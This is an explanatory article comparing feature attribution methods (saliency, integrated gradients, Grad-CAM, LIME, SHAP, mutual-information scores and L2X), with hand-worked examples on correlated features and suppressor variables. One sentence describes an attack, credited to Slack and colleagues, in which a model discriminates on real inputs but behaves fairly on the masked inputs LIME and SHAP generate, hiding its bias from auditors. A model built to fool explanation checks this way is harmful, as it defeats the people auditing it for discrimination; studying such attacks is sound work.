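# Mutual-information attribution compared with saliency, integrated gradients and other feature attribution methods on tabular and image data

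## Background: what attribution methods measure and how they are tested

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much the prediction depends on each input feature. The features may be the columns of a table, such as a patient's age, or the pixels of a photograph. Researchers have proposed dozens of scoring methods since the early 2010s. Most either use the gradients of the model's output with respect to its inputs or remove features and record how the output changes. A smaller group uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

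Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ordering of features, and 0 would mean no relation. Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods compute different things. Distinguishing it from error requires knowing what each method computes and what it would mean for a score to be wrong.

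### Classifiers and their features

A trained classifier takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and returns a score for each class. Attribution methods explain one class at a time, so f(x) here means the score for that class. In a table, each row is an input and each column is a feature. In an image, the features may be single pixels (10,000 in a 100 by 100 image) or patches of neighbouring pixels. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature, which for an image can be shown as a heatmap.

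Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of feature scores fit a single prediction, so every method needs its own assumptions about what "important" means.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that a feature that matters globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. For example, income could determine most loan decisions but make no difference for an applicant with a recent bankruptcy.

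### Methods that follow gradients

The oldest of the common methods for deep networks is saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, where the size of a feature's weight shows how much the feature counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one input x a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of f:

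saliencyᵢ(x) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

For a colour pixel, the saliency map uses the largest value across the colour channels. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs very little compute. It assumes that tiny changes around x reveal what the prediction depends on. A related method, input times gradient, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, as one would multiply a coefficient by a value in a linear model. It treats zero as the absence of a feature.

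Saliency and input times gradient both fail where f is flat, a problem usually called saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, and the feature accounts for all of that change. But the curve has levelled off by x = 1, where the derivative is only about 0.034. Both methods therefore give the feature a score of about 0.034, which makes it look almost irrelevant.

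Integrated gradients (IG) is a repair for saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent" (a black image, say), and add up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line. The IG scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. On the saturated curve, with baseline 0, the integral is 0.993, which is the full change. The method assumes that f is differentiable almost everywhere and that the baseline represents absence.

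IG's attributions depend heavily on the second assumption. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, though the model and input are the same. Sarpong and Commey use this case to argue that neither result is an error, since each is relative to a different baseline. That is reasonable, but the zero from the second baseline would mislead a user who wants to know which features the model uses at all. A black baseline causes the same problem on images. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels always get zero attribution, however much they affect the prediction.

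Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with convolutional networks, whose inner layers turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on. They average the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, and then combine the maps:

Grad-CAM(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all grid positions

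Grad-CAM applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves only evidence in favour of the class. The result is a small grid, 14 by 14 for the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, which is then stretched to the size of the image. The method depends on the assumption that a position in the last convolutional layer still corresponds to the same place in the image.

### Methods that remove features

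The other large family of methods measures how the output changes when a feature is missing. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 existing methods of this kind by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it condenses the results into scores. Since most models cannot accept an input with missing features, "removing" a feature nearly always means replacing it with something else.

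Occlusion is the plainest case. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. The score of a patch p is the drop it causes:

occlusionₚ(x) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Occlusion assumes that the cover is neutral and that each patch affects the output independently of the others. Suppose f returns 1 when at least one of two features is present, and an input contains both. Covering either one alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

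LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It switches off random combinations of features, runs f on each of the resulting masked inputs z, and fits a simple linear model g to the outputs. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to masked inputs that resemble x, and Ω(g) penalises explanations with too many features. The coefficients of g are the scores. On images the features are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and switching one off means greying it out. LIME assumes that f is roughly linear in the presence and absence of these pieces near x. Its inventors give a case that it cannot handle: if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, no superpixel's presence or absence explains that.

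SHAP comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who cooperate, by letting them join in every possible order and averaging what each adds on arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take features as the players. If v(S) is the payoff of a set S of features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

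summed over all sets S that lack i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. For the payoff, Lundberg and Lee chose the model's average output once the features in S have their known values, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. In the either-or example above, with 0 as the output when both features are absent, whichever feature arrives first earns the whole 1, so each gets 1/2 where occlusion gave zero. The scores are complete in the same sense as IG's, except that the reference point is the average prediction.

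Exact scores require the payoff of all 2^d sets of features, more than a million when d is 20, so software usually works from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a LIME-style regression yields exact Shapley values if LIME's weights π are replaced with a particular set of weights that they derived. The average inside v(S) is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely the missing values are given the known ones. Many implementations instead draw the missing values from the dataset without regard to the known ones, as if features were independent. This version is called marginal SHAP, and the original is called conditional SHAP. The two agree when features are independent but can otherwise differ greatly.

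### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because its outcome is easier to guess. Mutual information is the drop in the uncertainty about Y once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric in X and Y. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in the entropy of Y from learning X when Z is already known: I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

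For example, suppose a game pays a prize when two fair coins, A and B, both land heads, and let Y record whether the prize is paid. The chance of a prize is one in four, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. Tails on A rules out the prize and heads leaves an even chance of it, so seeing A leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Hence I(A;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Seeing B as well removes the remaining uncertainty, so I(B;Y|A) = 0.5 bits. The two values add up to H(Y), but they differ only because A was seen first, since the coins play identical roles in the game.

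Changing the rule makes the difference between plain and conditional mutual information much larger. If the prize is won when the coins match, A alone gives no information about the outcome, so I(A;Y) = 0, but B gives one full bit once A is known. If instead B is a copy of A and the prize is won when A lands heads, each coin alone gives one full bit, and B adds nothing once A is known. The conditional quantity can therefore be larger or smaller than the plain one, so it matters which one a method uses.

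These are averages over many tosses, which makes mutual information a global measure. Its local counterpart, pointwise mutual information, compares the probability of the actual outcome before and after seeing a feature: log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]. Under the first rule, seeing heads on A when the prize follows gives log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. When no prize follows, heads gives −0.585 bits, because it lowered the probability of that outcome from 0.75 to 0.5. The average over all cases is again 0.311 bits.

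### Where the information methods belong

For a classifier, Y is the predicted class and the Xᵢ are the features. The simplest information score is I(Xᵢ;Y), computed for each feature separately. For a column with a few categories, estimating it takes little more than counting, but the score misses features that are informative only in combination, as in the matching-coins example.

Subset selection avoids this by scoring features together and choosing the k features whose joint information I(X_S;Y) is largest. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to single predictions with L2X, which trains a network to choose a different subset for each input. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise inside an image classifier to find the regions where noise would harm the prediction most. Sarpong and Commey classify it as an input-perturbation method.

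The fourth kind keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff. Covert and colleagues worked out when the resulting score measures information. Let the payoff v(S) be the negative of the model's average log loss when it has only the features in S. If the model predicts as well as those features allow, its average log loss is H(Y|X_S), the remaining uncertainty about Y. Then v(S) = −H(Y|X_S) = I(X_S;Y) − H(Y), which is mutual information up to a constant. The same argument for one labelled example gives pointwise mutual information. Ordinary SHAP on a classifier differs only in that its payoff is the predicted probability rather than the logarithm of that probability.

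Most information methods are therefore removal methods that measure the effect of removal in bits. The exact correspondence requires that missing features be drawn from their conditional distribution given the known ones, and that the model be optimal. Covert and colleagues concede that models are rarely optimal in practice, though a payoff defined by the model's own output instead of the true label does not require an optimal model.

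| Family | What the score is | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input times gradient | Slope of f at the input | f is nearly linear around the input |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up from baseline to input | The baseline stands for absence |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of inner feature maps | Positions in the last layer match places in the image |
| Occlusion, LIME | Change in f under masking | The fill value is neutral |
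| SHAP | Average change in f over all orders | The payoff treats missing features sensibly |
| Single-feature information | Bits that one feature carries about the output | Features matter separately |
| Subset selection, such as L2X | Membership in the most informative set | A network can learn to find that set |
| Information bottleneck, such as IBA | Information that must get past the noise | Noise in a layer removes information about the matching place |
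| Shapley values with an information payoff | Average gain in bits over all orders | Predictions from partial inputs are accurate |

### Faithfulness and used features

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the features the model uses. A model uses a feature if changing that feature's value changes the output for some setting of the other features. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, that an explanation can have either without the other, and that people who see a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

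*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, describes an image classifier that labels a photograph of a dog and a book as "greyhound" with 35% probability. Saliency highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. We cannot tell from the picture whether Grad-CAM failed or the network relied on the book.

A good match with human annotation is weak evidence that an attribution map is faithful, because a classifier may rely on features that people would not mark. Selvaraju and colleagues reported in 2016 that, for the network's top prediction, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object 56.5% of the time, against 61.1% for boxes drawn from saliency maps. That result is useful for locating objects, but a faithful map can still fail this test. Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the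 snow in the background, and a faithful map of it would highlight the snow instead of the animal.

If f ignores a feature, its derivative is zero everywhere, so saliency and IG always give it zero. They can also give zero to a feature that f uses, as the saturation and black pixel examples show. Information scores, by contrast, can credit a feature that f ignores. If a model reads coin A and ignores B, which is a copy of A, I(B;Y) is still a full bit. Covert and colleagues give the same warning about every removal method that respects the data distribution, including conditional SHAP. Such credit is a mistake when the goal is to explain what the model computes, but it may be useful for studying the data, for example when an innocent-looking column stands in for a sensitive one.

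### Three kinds of test

Checking faithfulness is hard because, for most real models, nobody knows which features the model uses. Researchers have settled on three kinds of test.

- Remove features and watch the output. The tester masks the features with the highest scores, a few at a time, and a steep fall in the output counts in the attribution's favour.
- Randomise the network's weights. The tester replaces what the network has learned with random numbers and computes the attribution again; a map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned.
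- Compare with known ground truth. The tester builds the data or the network by hand, so as to know the used features in advance, and checks whether the attribution finds them.

The first test works on any model, but the masking causes problems. The second can reveal failures, but a map that passes it may still be uninformative. The third is the most direct, though hand-built cases are simpler than the models people want to explain. If only the data are artificial, a network trained on them may also have learned something other than the intended rule.

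### Why masked inputs are a problem

Training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data, but removal tests can produce inputs unlike them, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle or a table row with a pensioner's work history and an age of zero. When the output falls on such an input, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the oddity of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and Wang and colleagues still listed it as unresolved in 2024.

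Suppose two columns of zeros and ones, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. One model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and a third returns their product. All three give identical outputs on every real row, so any score that depends only on those rows and outputs, including mutual information, is the same for all three, even though the models use different features. Telling them apart requires inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. These formulas define the output for such inputs, but the training data doesn't determine what a trained network would return for them.

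An attacker can also exploit this gap. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack, devised by Slack and colleagues, in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the unnatural ones that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with likely values given the rest of the input. This keeps masked inputs realistic but again gives credit to copies the model doesn't use. Another is to train a network on randomly masked inputs, so that it learns to handle them. Covert and colleagues prove that such a network, if optimal and if the masks are independent of the data, predicts exactly what averaging over the conditional distribution would give. Under those conditions, it can fairly measure how much information a set of features holds. It doesn't show whether the original model uses those features, because the original wasn't trained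 on masked inputs.

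## A three-feature model worked by hand

Let S and N be two independent fair bits, where S is a signal that someone wants to recover and N is interference. A table has three columns: X₁ = S + N, X₂ = N, and X₃ = S. The model f = X₁ − X₂ subtracts the interference and returns S exactly. It ignores X₃, which would have worked just as well on its own.

Only four rows ever occur, each with probability 1/4:

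| S | N | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the formula, changing X₁ or X₂ changes the output, but changing X₃ never does. The ground truth is therefore that the model uses only X₁ and X₂.

### Gradients and Shapley values

The model is linear, so its gradient is (1, −1, 0) on every row. Saliency takes the absolute values, which gives (1, 1, 0).

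The IG scores for the last row, x = (2, 1, 1), use a baseline of zeros. Each feature's score is its gradient times its distance from the baseline, which gives (2, −1, 0). The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

For a linear model, the marginal SHAP score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its mean (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). The means here are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the scores are (1, −0.5, 0). They add up to 0.5, the amount by which this output exceeds the average output.

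IG and SHAP differ here only in their baseline. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods agree on any differentiable additive model when they share a baseline. With the average row (1, 0.5, 0.5) as its baseline, IG also gives (1, −0.5, 0).

All of these methods correctly give X₃ a score of 0. On a single row, though, a method can also give 0 to a feature the model uses, as happened with the black pixels. On the row (1, 0, 1), IG with the zero baseline scores X₂ as 0, and marginal SHAP scores X₁ as 0 because X₁ is at its mean.

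### Scores in bits

On the rows that occur, f always equals S, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. The single-feature information scores are:

- X₁: 0.5 bits. A value of 0 or 2 reveals S, but a value of 1, which comes up half the time, leaves S a coin toss.
- X₂: 0 bits. The interference alone says nothing about the signal.
- X₃: 1 bit. It is the signal.

The unused feature ranks first, and one of the two used features scores zero. These scores are exact, so more data would not improve them.

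X₂ scores zero because it is informative only in combination with X₁. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds half a bit because it determines the output when X₁ = 1. The matching-coins game was a purer case of this interaction. A score computed for one feature at a time misses such interactions, however accurately it is estimated.

Conditioning each feature on the other two gives (0, 0, 0), so it does not fix the problem. Any two columns of this table determine the third, so the remaining feature adds no information. The result would be the same for every possible model here, including one that simply returned X₃.

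Shapley values with an information payoff average over all the contexts between these extremes. Let T stand for a set of features, since S already names a bit, and let the payoff be I(X_T; f). A feature that joins the set T then earns I(Xᵢ; f | X_T), as *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) derives for SAGE, a global Shapley method. With three features there are six orders to check:

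| Order of arrival | Gain of X₁ | Gain of X₂ | Gain of X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 |

X₂ now gets some credit, from the one order in which it follows X₁ and precedes X₃. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves more generally that, with log loss and an optimal model, a conditional SAGE value is zero only if the feature adds no information in any context. Features like X₂ therefore get a nonzero value, but X₃ still takes more than half of the total. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses local versions of these scores.

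### The same model on independent columns

Shuffling each column separately leaves the model and each column's distribution unchanged but removes the relations between columns. All 12 combinations of values can then occur, and f takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.81 bits.

Knowing X₁ leaves only the 1 bit of uncertainty in X₂, so X₁ carries 0.81 bits. Knowing X₂ leaves the 1.5 bits of uncertainty in X₁, so X₂ carries 0.31. X₃ carries none. The other two information scores also come right:

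| Score, in bits, for X₁, X₂, X₃ | Original rows | Independent columns |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.81, 0.31, 0 |
| Each feature given both others | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0 |
| Shapley with information payoff | 0.33, 0.08, 0.58 | 1.16, 0.66, 0 |

The model and the unit of measurement stayed the same. Only the correlation between the columns was removed, so the correlation must have caused the mismatch.

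The reverse check supports the same conclusion, since a method that doesn't use bits goes wrong on the original rows if it accounts for their correlations. Conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0, 0.25) at (2, 1, 1), so the unused X₃ ties with X₁. At (1, 1, 0) it gives X₃ a score of −1/3 and each of the used features only −1/12. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed that when a column is duplicated, conditional SHAP credits the copy that the model doesn't use, and marginal SHAP does not.

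Single-feature information misses the matching-coins rule even though the coins are independent and the model uses both. Conditioning on all the other features catches that rule, and it works under a weaker condition than independence. If every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring, a feature has positive information given all the others exactly when f uses it. Even when some combinations never occur, an unused feature still scores zero, because the used ones already fix the output. The only possible error is a zero for a used feature, as happened with (0, 0, 0). Near-copies cause a milder version of this problem, in which used features get positive but tiny scores that mostly reflect how often the copies disagree.

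Shuffling has the same drawback as masking. It feeds the model unnatural rows such as (0, 1, 0), where f returns −1, a value it never produces on real data.

### What the score is about

An information score needs a second variable, and there are two natural candidates: the true label and the model's output. Neither is the same as the effect of changing a feature. If the label is S, the model is perfect and the two information scores coincide, which makes the distinction easy to overlook. Suppose instead that someone uses this model to predict N, a job it is useless for. The three targets then give three different answers:

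- Information about the true label: (0.5, 1, 0).
- Information about the model's output: (0.5, 0, 1).
- Effect on the output of raising a feature by one: (1, −1, 0).

X₂ is the best predictor of the label. On its own it carries no information about the model's output, yet it changes the output as much as X₁ does. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, warns more generally that a variable can matter to the model's output while being irrelevant to the target. Papers do not always say whether they mean relevance to the output or to the target, but some do. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, states that its normalised conditional information score describes the model's output.

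The gap between the first two answers can be useful. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) compute Shapley values from measures of statistical dependence, separately for the labels, the predictions and the model's errors. They use the differences to detect a badly specified model or data that have drifted since training. In the example above, a user who saw that X₂ predicts the label perfectly but carries no information about the model's output would know that something was wrong.

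### True to the model or true to the data

Most of the argument over these targets has been among users of SHAP, who must choose between the marginal and the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal version is right, because an explanation should say what happens when someone sets an input to a value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds the practical objection that the conditional version is very sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive scores.

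Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". In one demonstration, they used health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. They suggest using such credit to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders left out.

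They then tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For the task suited to explaining the model, they trained a logistic regression on loan data and let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change produced by resetting it to the average, so no other order could have lowered the predicted risk faster.

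Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test of whether attributions reflect the data. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they shared credit with the genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal scores achieved much of the same sharing when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. So a researcher who wants to spread credit over correlated genes can choose a model that does this and still use an attribution that describes the model faithfully.

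*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes that the model alone is the natural thing to explain. It argues that marginal scores take the model out of the setting where people apply it, which makes them a poor guide to its effects on real populations. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, regard marginal and conditional scores as valid for different users and propose an algorithm that reports both. Reporting both seems sensible where it is practical. In the three-feature example, a reader who saw both (1, −0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0, 0.25) would learn that X₃ carries the signal but the model doesn't use it.

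### Should a suppressor count as important?

X₂ is a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from a feature that is associated with it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading, which makes age a suppressor.

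Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have argued that attribution methods should not call such a feature important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then derived how common methods treat a signal-plus-noise column and a noise column, built like X₁ and X₂. In its general two-feature model, gradients, IG, LIME and both versions of SHAP all credit the suppressor, whose weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

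The argument rests on how people use explanations. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted will probably conclude that age predicts the disease. A scientist may spend money following up a highlighted gene that has nothing to do with the outcome. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to cancel its influence on another column, and an employer cannot tell this from discrimination by looking at an attribution score.

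On the opposing view, an explanation of a model should report which features the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom of IG. The axiom requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. This requirement is useful in practice. If the instrument that records X₂ breaks and always reads 1, the model f = X₁ − X₂ gives wrong answers on half of the rows. An engineer whose attribution method had scored X₂ at zero would have no reason to check that instrument.

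The disagreement is partly about what it means to change a feature. Overwriting the X₂ entry of the row (2, 1, 1) with 0 moves the output from 1 to 2. But changing the interference before measurement moves X₁ and X₂ together, so the output stays at S. Haufe and colleagues describe a nearly identical model and conclude that such cases call the notion of "using a feature" into question. Janzing and colleagues had already offered an answer, which is to separate the properties of an object in the world from the numbers given to the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever relations hold among the properties. On that reading f uses X₂, and this is the sense of "used feature" that faithfulness requires.

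The remedies for suppressors don't make attributions faithful to the model either. The pattern method, one remedy that Wilming and colleagues commend, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the output. Here that gives (0.25, 0, 0.25). The suppressor now scores zero, but the unused copy X₃ scores as high as X₁. The statistical association requirement doesn't force this result, because it only requires unassociated features to score zero. Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient. They also grant that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs, a doctor worried about confounding and a regulator checking for bias need different explanations.

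In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) attribute the problem to collider bias, a false association that appears when one conditions on a common effect. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, so among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to lower the risk of diabetes. Their remedy is to calculate the scores as if someone had set the glucose level, instead of conditioning on the observed level, which brings the breakfast's score to zero. The method can still detect interactions, which single-feature scores cannot, but it requires knowing which variables cause which. It also explains the true label, so it does not show which features a particular model uses.

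The dispute affects how to read benchmarks, because many treat the class-related pixels as the correct answer. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) placed small block shapes on noisy 8 by 8 images and tested 16 attribution methods. Smoothing the background, which correlates neighbouring pixels, made the methods less accurate at finding the shapes. Three of five whitening techniques, which transform the data to remove correlations, brought average accuracy almost back to the level of the unsmoothed images, though the gains varied a good deal between methods. That fits the diagnosis from the three-feature example. But Clark and colleagues trained a new model on each whitened dataset, and a model trained on correlated pixels may use the background, so some of the "errors" on the smoothed images could be faithful to the model.

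With photographs, the mere presence of a conspicuous feature may affect attributions more than suppression does. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. They then applied five attribution methods, including IG and a gradient-based version of SHAP, to test images with and without the watermark. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received. Whether it had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%, even though the networks trained with that clue clearly relied on it. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

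The watermark affected even networks trained without it, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images carried it, so giving it some credit was fair. It is much harder to defend giving it nearly the same credit in these networks as in those that had learned to use it as evidence. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

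## Choosing features by mutual information: L2X and its retest

The information scores for the three-feature model came from counting four rows. Counting doesn't work for images of 784 pixels because hardly any image occurs twice, so information methods for images and wide tables train neural networks to estimate the information. L2X, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Explain*, does this for single predictions. It did well in its first tests in 2018, but a retest three years later found that its choice of features could reveal the answer by itself, regardless of their values.

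### What L2X maximises

L2X trains a selector network that takes the whole input x and returns a set S of k features, with k set by the user. It looks for the selector that maximises

I(X_S; Y)

where Y is the class according to the classifier, not the true label.

Chen and colleagues proved that the best selector picks, for each x, the set with the smallest value of

E[−log₂ p(Y | x_S)]

Here p(Y | x_S) is the best possible prediction from those k values alone, and the average weights each class by the probability the classifier gives it on the full input. The result is the average length, in bits, of a message that reports the classifier's answer to someone who knows only x_S.

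Even a selector that perfectly maximises this objective can choose features that the classifier ignores. In the three-feature model with k = 1, for example, always choosing X₃ would be optimal, although the classifier doesn't use it.

### Turning the objective into a loss

For a fixed set S, mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log₂ p(Y | X_S)]

The choice of features has no effect on H(Y), so only the second part matters. It contains the distribution p(Y | X_S), which is unknown for a real classifier, and L2X puts a second network in its place, the predictor q. This can only lower the average. If a class really has probability 0.9 and the predictor gives it 0.7, for instance, the average log probability drops by 0.17 bits. In general the drop is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Hence

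I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y | X_S)]

The right-hand side, called a variational lower bound, never exceeds the true mutual information, and a better predictor brings the two closer. L2X trains the selector and the predictor together to make this bound as large as possible.

Ideally, each set of features would have its own predictor, but there are 211,876 ways to choose just 4 patches out of 49, so L2X uses one network for all of them. The network receives the full-length input with the unselected features set to zero.

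There is one more obstacle. Picking a set is an all-or-nothing act, so it has no gradient, and without a gradient the selector cannot learn. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. Take the case of choosing one feature, and let pᵢ be the probability that the selector gives to feature i. Draw a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature and compute the noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). The feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ is then a random draw with exactly the probabilities pᵢ. "The largest" still has no gradient, so L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation:

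Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The numbers Cᵢ add up to 1. At a low temperature τ (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), one feature usually gets nearly all of the total. To choose k features, L2X draws these numbers k times and sets Vᵢ to the largest Cᵢ that feature i got in any draw. The predictor's input is Vᵢxᵢ for every i. If two draws land on the same feature, the set has fewer than k members.

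After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the k features with the highest weights. It explains a prediction with one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP run the original model many times for each input.

### The tests of 2018

Chen and colleagues first used four synthetic tables, where they knew which columns had produced the labels. The first three tables each have ten columns, all independent normal variables.

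| Table | What decides the class |
|---|---|
| XOR | The product of two features |
| Orange skin | The sum of the squares of four features |
| Nonlinear additive | Four features, each passed through its own curve and then added |
| Switch | One feature decides whether the orange-skin rule applies to one group of four or the additive rule to another group of four |

They trained a neural network on each table and explained its predictions with L2X, saliency, input times gradient, LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the output and a reference output back through the network's layers. Each method ranked the features of 10,000 inputs. The score for an input was the median rank of its true features, so lower was better.

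L2X beat all the other methods on the nonlinear additive and switch datasets. On XOR it tied for first with DeepLIFT and SHAP, and on orange skin every method came close to the optimum. L2X also explained the 10,000 inputs faster than SHAP and LIME, even including its training time.

The median rank can hide a missed feature, though, most easily on the switch table. Each input there has five true features, so a perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 5, with a median of 3. If a method ranks the four features of the active rule first and the switching feature last, the median is still 3. The method gets a perfect score despite missing the feature that determines which rule applies. This matters for L2X, which tends to drop the switching feature.

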